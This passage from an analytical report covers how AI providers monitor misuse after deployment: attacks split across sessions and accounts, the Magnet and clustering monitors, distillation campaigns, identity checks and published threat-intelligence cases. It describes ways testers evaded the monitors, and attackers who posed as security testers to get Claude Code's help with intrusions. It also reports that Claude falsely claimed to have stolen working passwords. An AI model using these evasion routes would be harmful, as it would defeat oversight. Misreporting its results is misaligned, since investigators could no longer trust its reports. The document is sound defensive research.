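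Spreading the parts over several conversations helps the attacker further. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried two harmful projects on nine models and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the components. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. The failed attempts also included fewer refusals when the parts were separate, which suggests the models refused less because no single conversation contained the whole project. But two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were no easier to exploit this way, and two projects are too few to show how general the effect is.

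Monitors have the same difficulty. The best ones that Pramod and colleagues tested did well on tasks split into parts, but all the parts were in one transcript. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes an attack in which one model divides a hacking exercise among AI agents on separate accounts. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

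Researchers staged all of these attacks, so the results do not show how often real users do the same. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that estimating this would require private usage logs that outside researchers don't have.

### Following one account

If all the conversations come from one account, the provider already has a reason to consider them together and only has to decide how to combine them. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation writes a report on the account. Magnet, a system that Isak and Dressman propose, fills in a checklist.

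Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. Phishing, for example, needs a copied login page and a deceptive email. After each session, a language model reads the AI system's replies and marks each component 1 if the user obtained it and 0 if not. Magnet then combines the account's sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts as 1 if it was marked 1 in any session. Magnet flags the account once the user has obtained a set share of the components for any one attack.

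As a harmless example, suppose a monitor has to detect people planning a surprise party. It has a checklist of four components and flags an account that has three of them.

| Session | Guest list | Invitation | Cake order | Cover story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Friday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All sessions combined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

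No session contains more than one component, but by Sunday the account has three and Magnet flags it. The second guest list on Friday makes no difference, and neither would 50 sessions about gardening. Averaging the sessions would instead give one component in four, and the gardening sessions would bring that average close to zero.

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios and compared it with two other detectors. One judged each session separately, and the other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and had a language model judge them together. The counts in this table assume that the test had 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, a split that matches the published percentages.

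| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. The detector that judged sessions separately was right about almost everything it flagged, but it missed more than half of the attacks. Its F1 is 61.0%, while an ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 70.4%.

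The test is good evidence that combining sessions helps, since both detectors that did so caught at least 46 more attacks. But Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that used the 20 most suspicious messages, which is weak evidence that a checklist is the best way to combine sessions. Magnet's advantage was clearer when the researchers filled a history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%. The other detector's recall fell from 59% to 43% because the copies made up most of the 20 messages it used.

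Half of the scenarios were attacks, so the high precision would not carry over to real traffic. Six false alarms in 168 harmless histories is a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At that rate, a service with a million accounts would flag about 36,000 innocent ones. The real rate might be lower, because the harmless histories seem to have included failed attacks, which are easier than ordinary chats to mistake for successful attacks.

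Magnet ignores what users say about their purpose. Isak and Dressman defend this by arguing that users can easily invent a purpose, whereas the components they have obtained are on record. But honest people obtain the same components. A professional party planner would complete the surprise-party checklist in a week, and a company that trains staff to recognise phishing might well complete the phishing checklist. So a reviewer would still need to know the user's purpose before acting.

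This problem grows over time because an OR never removes a component. An account that someone uses for varied work over several years will gradually fill in many checklists. The provider could let old entries expire, but it would then miss slow projects. The checklist takes almost no storage, so a provider could keep it after deleting the conversations, as Anthropic does with safety scores. The monitor could then cover a longer period without private text being at risk for longer.

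Magnet also finds only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and it connects activity only within a single user ID. Someone who used four accounts for the four parts of the party would have only one component on each.

### Grouping conversations from different accounts

The clustering monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* works without knowing who owns the accounts. It looks for suspicious conversations that resemble each other. Clio groups a stored batch of conversations in a similar way, but this monitor has to place each new request while the user waits:

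1. An ordinary monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model produces an embedding of the conversation.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. If the nearest is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and discards duplicates.
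5. A second language model steps in if the new conversation has a high score, or if enough suspicious conversations from other accounts have collected nearby. It reads them together and decides whether to block the request.

The last step adds up several weak signals. Suppose the ordinary monitor blocks any conversation that scores 0.8 or higher, and the system calls the second model when a cluster's five highest scores total at least 2. If five accounts each had one conversation that scored 0.45, the ordinary monitor would block none of them. But if those conversations fell into one cluster, their scores would total 2.25 and the second model would read all five.

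Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. If a million stored conversations form 2,000 clusters, the system makes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. The monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of requests. The rest mostly had to wait for the second model.

To test the monitor, the researchers hid 50 staged attacks in harmless traffic from public records of coding agents and web chats. They blocked conversations at various thresholds and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests.

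- With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while blocking 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% while blocking 2.7%.
- With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, with both blocking about 1.5% of harmless conversations.
- To catch 85% of attacks in the larger traffic, the clustering monitor had to block 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the ordinary monitor 9%.

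The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In the larger traffic, its time to detection on the paper's measure was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor.

The researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. These figures don't show by how much, because the monitors blocked different shares of harmless conversations at the two traffic levels. Even the larger test was far easier than real monitoring, because about one conversation in 100 was part of an attack. False alarms would matter less in post hoc monitoring, where the provider could also use a stronger model to regroup all its stored conversations overnight.

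Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters spent two months trying to evade it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous old conversations stayed in clusters too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to search several related clusters at once and to show the second model only the most suspicious conversations. They acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

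The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers tend to reuse variations of a prompt that nearly worked, even after switching accounts, so their attempts are similar. Catching jailbreaks may prove more useful than the monitor's intended purpose, because repeated jailbreak attempts resemble each other more than the separate parts of a project do.

Requests that serve the same goal can look unrelated unless one already suspects the goal, as with a guest list and a cake order for a party. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* tries to address this by searching past requests for those that serve the same goal, even if their subjects differ. The paper presents its method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence. The method would require the provider to store and search sensitive histories, and attackers could still defeat it by spreading their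 requests over several accounts.

### Distillation campaigns

In unauthorized distillation, every prompt may be harmless on its own, since the questions can be ordinary maths or programming problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that any business might send, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

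In that February 2026 report, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations. Anthropic says it connected the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other firms that had seen the same activity. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing.

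The campaigns Anthropic described in September were larger. The table's figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes each campaign to the company with high confidence.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
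| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Some of these campaigns were much easier to notice than others. At its peak, Alibaba's sent nearly 3 million requests a day, more than 800 per account, and each request contained the same fixed prompt. Anthropic says that Moonshot, by contrast, secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and kept some of the answers for training. These requests resembled ordinary use because real people had written them. During the ten-day period in the table, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, fewer than six per account per day.

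*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how much a provider could detect from the questions alone. Khilar inserted artificial campaigns into a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none of which was unusually active. The monitors looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusual in the same way, and compared them with groups that had formed naturally in earlier weeks. Khilar finished designing the monitors before testing them on 17 later weeks.

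In those weeks, the three main detectors caught 86% to 100% of simple campaigns, which sent questions from a public maths dataset. They raised false alarms in about 2% of tests without a campaign. When half of each account's questions came from ordinary users, the best detector caught 50% to 96% of campaigns, depending on the test, but the other two caught none.

The colluding accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. In earlier tests where they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would make up 2.5% only if Claude had 140,000 accounts in total. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so the real share must have been far smaller. Khilar describes the result for realistic deployments as negative.

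Ordinary users can also look coordinated. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's software may send one template from many accounts. A monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than any innocent group that week. When ten innocent accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions, as a customer testing the model might, the three detectors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of the later weeks. The detectors measured whether accounts had moved to the same topic together, which happens both when a company evaluates Claude and when a company copies it.

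A campaign that grows slowly is also hard to detect, because the monitor's baseline for normal activity comes from past weeks and may come to include the campaign. When Khilar tested this, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%.

Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and measured how much it improved at school-level maths. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an easily detected one, because questions that looked natural were less useful for training. This is somewhat reassuring for providers, but the result comes from one small model and one maths test. It may not apply to a company like Moonshot, which has a large supply of natural questions from its own customers.

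### Extending a few known accounts to the rest

Monitoring works better if the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. When Khilar's monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of them by looking for others that behaved similarly. The test favored the monitor by assuming that the provider knew the campaign's size and had the best possible thresholds.

A provider can also use the timing of requests to link accounts. A company with 40 accounts may run only eight programs that send requests, with each program waiting for an answer before it sends the next question from another account. About eight accounts are then busy at any moment, whereas the number busy among 40 unrelated people would vary much more. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measured such patterns using only the times when each request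 arrived and its answer finished.

Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 after 20 minutes. This held for several ways of dividing requests among accounts, on a test service with 742 accounts and on records from a real service with up to 3,069. Searching without any known accounts worked much less well and failed on the real records. Timing also can't show why accounts are working together. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and its pattern looked the same as a campaign's.

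The starting accounts usually have to come from a detector that examines content. Khilar quotes figures that Anthropic published in October 2026, which show that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours of the accounts starting a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Those figures are impressive, but they don't include recall, and the time to ban covers only accounts that the classifiers recognise.

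### When nothing connects the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proved that a provider cannot tell from the content of requests alone whether the people behind unlinked accounts are sharing the answers. The provider therefore needs evidence from outside the conversations, and that evidence can also mislead.

Payment cards, devices and internet addresses are the most obvious ways to link accounts. They can connect accounts whose content has nothing in common, including a new account opened by a banned user. The attacker in the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, for example, had a second ChatGPT account. But shared details can also link strangers, such as students who use the same library computer.

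Chance matches are also a serious problem in a large service, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one in a million chance of matching on some detail, the service will have about 500,000 false links, an average of one per account. Following these links would soon join strangers into large groups. Requiring a second, independent match with a chance of one in 1,000 would cut the false links to about 500. In practice, the details are often not independent, since a couple who share a card probably share a home network too.

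The opposite mistake is to treat one account as one person. Anthropic's September report describes an account that looked like a single user but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A checklist like Magnet's would combine all their requests and might flag a project that none of them was pursuing. The account logged in through proxy servers, which hide a user's real location, and Anthropic found that a group of accounts it had already banned had used the same servers.

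Anthropic says it tries to identify the organisation behind such networks instead of banning their accounts one at a time. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correct link between two accounts did not prove that the same company was using both.

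Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie with a phone. Organisations also have to give their registration number. Anthropic asks for verification when people use certain capabilities, during routine checks, and when it sees signs of abuse such as unauthorised resale. It bans suspicious accounts that fail the check.

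The check reduces users' privacy even if the company handles the documents well. It connects a legal name to private conversations, which could deter a dissident or someone asking about an abusive partner. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, stores the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data or share it for marketing. But users have to trust a second company with their documents, and a thief could do more harm with a passport image than with a password.

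Identity checks also exclude some people. Anthropic does not accept digital identity cards, photocopies or temporary paper documents. This affects people waiting for a replacement passport, people with only a digital licence, and refugees whose papers are missing. A blurry photo can also cause a failure, though users get several attempts and can ask for help. Sun and colleagues mention one alternative, a privacy-protecting credential through which a trusted body could confirm that a user is a real person who has not already registered, without giving the provider a name. This would limit the number of accounts per person, but people without papers might find the credential just as hard to get.

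Asking only suspicious accounts to verify themselves spares most users these problems. But a monitor has to flag an account first, so the check does little against an attacker whose accounts all look ordinary. Requiring verification for a few sensitive capabilities avoids that weakness and still leaves everyday use open to people without documents. This seems the better compromise where the possible harm is severe. Anthropic has similarly tightened the access routes for universities, security researchers and start-ups, because distillation campaigns had often used them to set up fraudulent accounts.

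The person who passed an identity check may not be the person using the account, because people can sell or lend their accounts. Two people with genuine passports can also each ask for help with half of a project, either from the same company or from different ones. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers, which can help them recognise a network that one of them has already found. But if a project is split between two companies and neither has noticed anything, each has only half of the record and no reason to ask for the rest.

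## Human investigation and what the published cases show

After software flags or links suspicious accounts, threat intelligence staff investigate them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on some of these investigations, and these reports are the best public evidence of what monitoring after release finds.

### From an alert to a confirmed campaign

An investigation may start with a flag from a classifier, a referral from the staff who enforce the company's rules, or a tip from outside. Tips can reveal misuse that the company's own monitoring missed. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an account in the Central African Republic that produced pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic found the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The project also confirmed the identities of people involved.

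Investigators then look for related activity. In another of Anthropic's cases, about 70 news websites looked independent but used the same hosting. Anthropic traced them to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency.

A model provider can see a user generate a fake news story, but not what happens to the story afterwards. Analysts therefore search the internet for the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Exact matches are strong evidence that somebody used the material, although OpenAI could not confirm how it reached those accounts.

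Intent can be harder to establish. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts, probably based in China, whose users drafted emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment, but it suspected an attempt to recruit informants because the users hid behind a fake company and their emails followed a pattern known from foreign intelligence services. It could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails. In a Cambodian fraud case, by contrast, some users identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

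Attribution can mean naming the person who used the AI system, the organisation they work for, or the client or government that ordered the work. Evidence that identifies one may be of little help in identifying the others. Anthropic named the advertising agency behind the 70 websites, but it could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles and found no evidence of government direction.

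Companies express their confidence in words such as "likely", "very likely" and "high confidence", without attaching percentages. Readers can therefore tell that OpenAI is surer of some conclusions than others, but not by how much.

### Three investigations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a group the company calls GTG-1002 (GTG is short for Generative Threat Group). Anthropic's September 2026 report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. OpenAI's February 2026 report includes an influence operation the company named No Bell. The table shows what the companies disclosed about each case.

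| | GTG-1002 | ShinyHunters affiliates | No Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to the investigation | Sustained attack activity on Claude | Not disclosed | A lead from Meta |
| How long the misuse lasted | Start date not disclosed; bans followed over ten days | About three weeks on one stolen key; total not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Harm before the bans | A handful of confirmed break-ins, with data stolen | Large data thefts and extortion | Articles on African news sites under a false identity |
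| Who was responsible | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence | Suspected members of a known criminal collective | A user probably in Russia; no organisation named |

GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators claimed to be testing defences for security companies, and each task they gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained. This supports the case for stateful monitoring, since Claude's training had not stopped the individual tasks.

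Anthropic's investigators spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign extended, with Claude helping them analyse the data. They concluded that software was running most of the attack, because Claude received several requests a second at the attack's peak and took in far more data than it wrote. They estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. An investigator therefore can't treat Claude's report of a successful theft as proof that it happened. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, in which the group stole login details and private data and may have handed its access to other teams. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not have ended that access.

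Anthropic's public summary attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because others could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details, and Klein said he could not reveal everything that supported the attribution.

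Anthropic also hasn't named the victims, or said how many accounts the group used or when the group started using Claude. Without a start date, outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring took days or months to catch them.

The ShinyHunters affiliates did more visible damage. They took over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. They also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but their claim is the only evidence Anthropic can report.

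The affiliates also stole API keys, which work like passwords for software that uses a model. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe another company and continue an attack on a nonprofit. The account details were the victim's, so a monitor would have had to notice a change in how the account was used. The same report describes a political hacker who used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign.

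Three weeks is a long time compared with the speed of these attacks. In one break-in, attackers went from a stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that found the stolen key within a day would still have been too late to protect that victim, but could have prevented much of what followed.

Anthropic doesn't disclose what alerted it to the affiliates, whether the key's owner noticed the theft first, or what ended the three weeks of use. Although the affiliates seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, Anthropic concluded from their similar methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. Similar methods are weaker evidence than shared servers or payments, because criminals copy each other. Anthropic therefore seems right to call the affiliates "suspected".

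In No Bell, a much smaller case, OpenAI banned one ChatGPT account used to write articles and social media posts about African politics, mostly praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The user sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager. The user also said that one article, which proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

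Many of the articles appeared on news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. The photograph published as his portrait also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The investigators also found a ChatGPT-written article on a Ghanaian website, with the dashes removed so carelessly that the text was garbled.

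OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name, but the operation attracted little interest on social media. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. The Breakout Scale measures how far an influence operation spreads, from 1 to 6. OpenAI rated this operation at the low end of category 4 because mainstream news sites had published some of the articles.

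The evidence for No Bell is the easiest to check, because the articles are public. But OpenAI doesn't identify the manager or say when the account became active, or whether its own monitor had flagged the account before Meta's lead. If it hadn't, the case is better evidence for sharing information between companies than for OpenAI's monitoring.

### What 832 banned accounts show

A larger sample can show patterns that single cases can't. Guru and colleagues catalogued attack techniques and scored the risk posed by each of the 832 banned accounts in their study, which ran from March 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations. It banned others in that period, but the study included only accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done.

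The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much Claude contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them. In an invented example with each part scored from 0 to 10, a hostile user who builds working malware with Claude's help might score 8, 9 and 0, with the 0 because nobody has yet identified a victim. Multiplying these scores gives zero, but adding them gives 17 out of 30, so the case still gets attention.

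However, very different cases can have the same total. An account that scored 5, 6 and 6 would also get 17, even though it had already caused some harm. Guru and colleagues point out that their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It is more useful for deciding which accounts deserve attention than for estimating damage.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, such as operating inside a network they have already broken into. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

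A change in detection could explain all of it. Suppose the sample contains 335 higher-risk accounts and 665 lower-risk ones. If Anthropic then becomes about 2.5 times as good at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts, while the attackers and everything else stay the same, the sample will contain about 850 higher-risk accounts, or 56% of the new total.

There is no evidence that detection improved by that much, and attackers probably did become more dangerous as models improved. That could explain the shift towards work inside networks, but so could Anthropic getting better at finding such work. The percentages don't support the researchers' claim that the number of attackers is growing, because a share can rise while the total falls.

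Technical skill was only weakly related to risk. After the researchers removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, which means that skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in that score. The number of attack techniques someone used was also weakly related to risk, with a correlation of 0.27.

If the same is true of attackers generally, investigators should not dismiss an account because its owner seems inexperienced, since the model may be supplying the missing expertise. But how the accounts were selected could have distorted the correlation. The most skilled attackers may have escaped detection, and harmless beginners may have done too little for anyone to classify. Anthropic might have found a stronger relationship between skill and risk if it could have included both groups.

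The clearest sign of high risk was using Claude to move from one computer to another within a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The difference is partly because the scoring method gives this activity a high weight.

### Google's view from the victims' side

Google has another source of evidence because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for the victims. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Gemini, and Google's own research. An investigator working for a victim can find signs of AI use even if the attacker used another company's model.

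SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) summarises the September edition, which covered the second quarter of the year. Mandiant traced one campaign to a suspected criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents helped compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Google also found a suspected Chinese espionage group using Gemini to design an automated system for testing networks. The system never got past development, and Google shut down the assets the group was using.

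The two cases show why both kinds of evidence matter. Google caught the espionage group during preparation because it could see the group's use of Gemini. Mandiant could investigate only after a break-in, when thousands of credentials were already at risk. But Mandiant's method can find attacks that leave no records with any model provider. Google suspects that another China-linked group ran open-weight models on its victims' cloud computers, in which case no model developer could have monitored its prompts because they never passed through a commercial API.

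Google reported in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. SecurityBrief Asia describes the finding more narrowly, saying Google had not seen such systems exploit previously unknown software flaws. That wording does not rule out autonomous attacks on known flaws.

Anthropic's report from the same month describes groups of AI agents attacking several victims for hours or days with minimal human supervision. This is compatible with Google's finding, because people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Google's statement soon became out of date. Ten weeks later, in November, Arghire (2026) covered a new finding in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. Google subtitled its November edition "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

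### Criticism of the GTG-1002 report

Security researchers strongly criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another specialist, known as djnn, who objected that little of the report could be verified. The article contrasts Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which published indicators for a group it believed was using AI.

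Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This reasonably answers the complaint that defenders received nothing useful, at least for organisations with those agreements. It doesn't help other organisations look for the attackers, and outside researchers still can't check Anthropic's conclusions.

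Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several cases, such as the attackers' network addresses, so outsiders can now test some of its claims. Anthropic doesn't say whether the criticism prompted it to include them.

Critics also questioned how much the AI had done by itself. Anthropic's summary described a large attack "executed without substantial human intervention". But Klein said that people did the hardest part of the operation, building the software that directed Claude, and reviewed Claude's work at several stages. He estimated that the attack would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% refers to the tactical work during the attack, so people could still have done most of the difficult preparation.

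Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack. But she said that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable Claude's work had been. Her criticism seems the most important for judging uplift. Anthropic has the records that could answer these questions, but it has published only summaries.

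Anthropic also corrected an error the day after publication. The report had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, but it should have said thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing, so the mistake doesn't undermine the conclusion that software was sending the requests. But it shows how easily a serious error can get into a report whose evidence outsiders can't examine.

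Press coverage added to the confusion. CyberScoop said Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins.

Some critics suspected a commercial or political motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta publishes such models, so LeCun had an interest too. Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant, which is a reason to ask for more evidence but doesn't show that the attack was invented.

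The attribution to China also drew objections. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. She suggested they wanted people to notice. The group may instead have chosen Claude because it was better at the work, and accepted the risk of losing its accounts.

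If Saade is right that careful state hackers usually avoid American models, the groups that Anthropic catches through post hoc monitoring will tend to be careless, desperate for the best model, or happy to be seen.

### What such reports can prove

The published cases show that monitoring finds some serious misuse. The evidence is strongest where outsiders can confirm it. The FBI had warned the public about fake law firms preying on fraud victims before OpenAI reported on a network running that scam. Anthropic's report on GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, fits earlier public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026, Microsoft had also described one of the methods that Anthropic found GTG-20006 using.

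The published cases can't show what share of misuse monitoring finds. Suppose a company finds ten misuse campaigns and publishes all of them. Its report would look the same whether those ten were 80% of all campaigns, for a total of about 12 or 13, or only 5%, for a total of 200.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it identified. Readers learn little from these cases about everyday fraud, which may do more damage in total. A report with more cases than the last one could reflect more misuse, more investigators or a greater willingness to publish.

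Attackers who make mistakes are probably overrepresented in published cases. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's systems. A more careful attacker would have left investigators less to find and might never have appeared in a report.

Drawing conclusions from what the companies did not find is also risky. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its newer Claude Fable and Mythos models among the September cases, and notes that Mythos has extra safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred models with weaker protections, or misused Fable and Mythos without Anthropic noticing.

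Even a well-documented case may not show how much harm the AI caused. The six tweets from the Rybar user came from a single prompt, yet one received over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another received only 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI reasonably concludes that audience size mattered more than the use of AI. The user could probably have written a tweet without help and reached about as many people.

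Investigators often have to rely on what offenders say about themselves. In the Cambodian fraud case, which involved a fake dating agency, the scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. The numbers are worth taking seriously because criminals keep accounts for their own use, but workers may exaggerate their results to impress a manager.

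A ban may also stop someone from using a model without stopping their campaign. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, though they had attracted almost no attention.

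This case is one of the best examples of what monitoring adds to safety training. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but OpenAI learned that the campaign had continued only from the later request. The same user's reports mentioned hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so OpenAI also learned about a much larger effort that mostly took place elsewhere. It learned this because the user came back to have a document edited, which a more careful person would not have done.

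Companies could make their reports more informative without revealing how their detectors work. For each case, they could publish when the misuse began, when they first noticed it, and whether their own monitor or an outsider found it. Readers could then calculate how long detection took and how often the company depended on tips. OpenAI disclosed that Meta provided the lead for No Bell, but didn't say how it found the fake dating agency or the fake law firms.

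## Bans, police referrals and warnings to victims

When a developer confirms misuse, or strongly suspects it, it can respond with anything from a warning to a call to the police. The more serious responses need better evidence because a mistake does more harm. The table suggests a reasonable minimum of evidence for each response, though companies set their own rules.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Harm if the company is wrong |
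|---|---|---|
| Warning | A probable breach of the rules | Little, beyond some annoyance |
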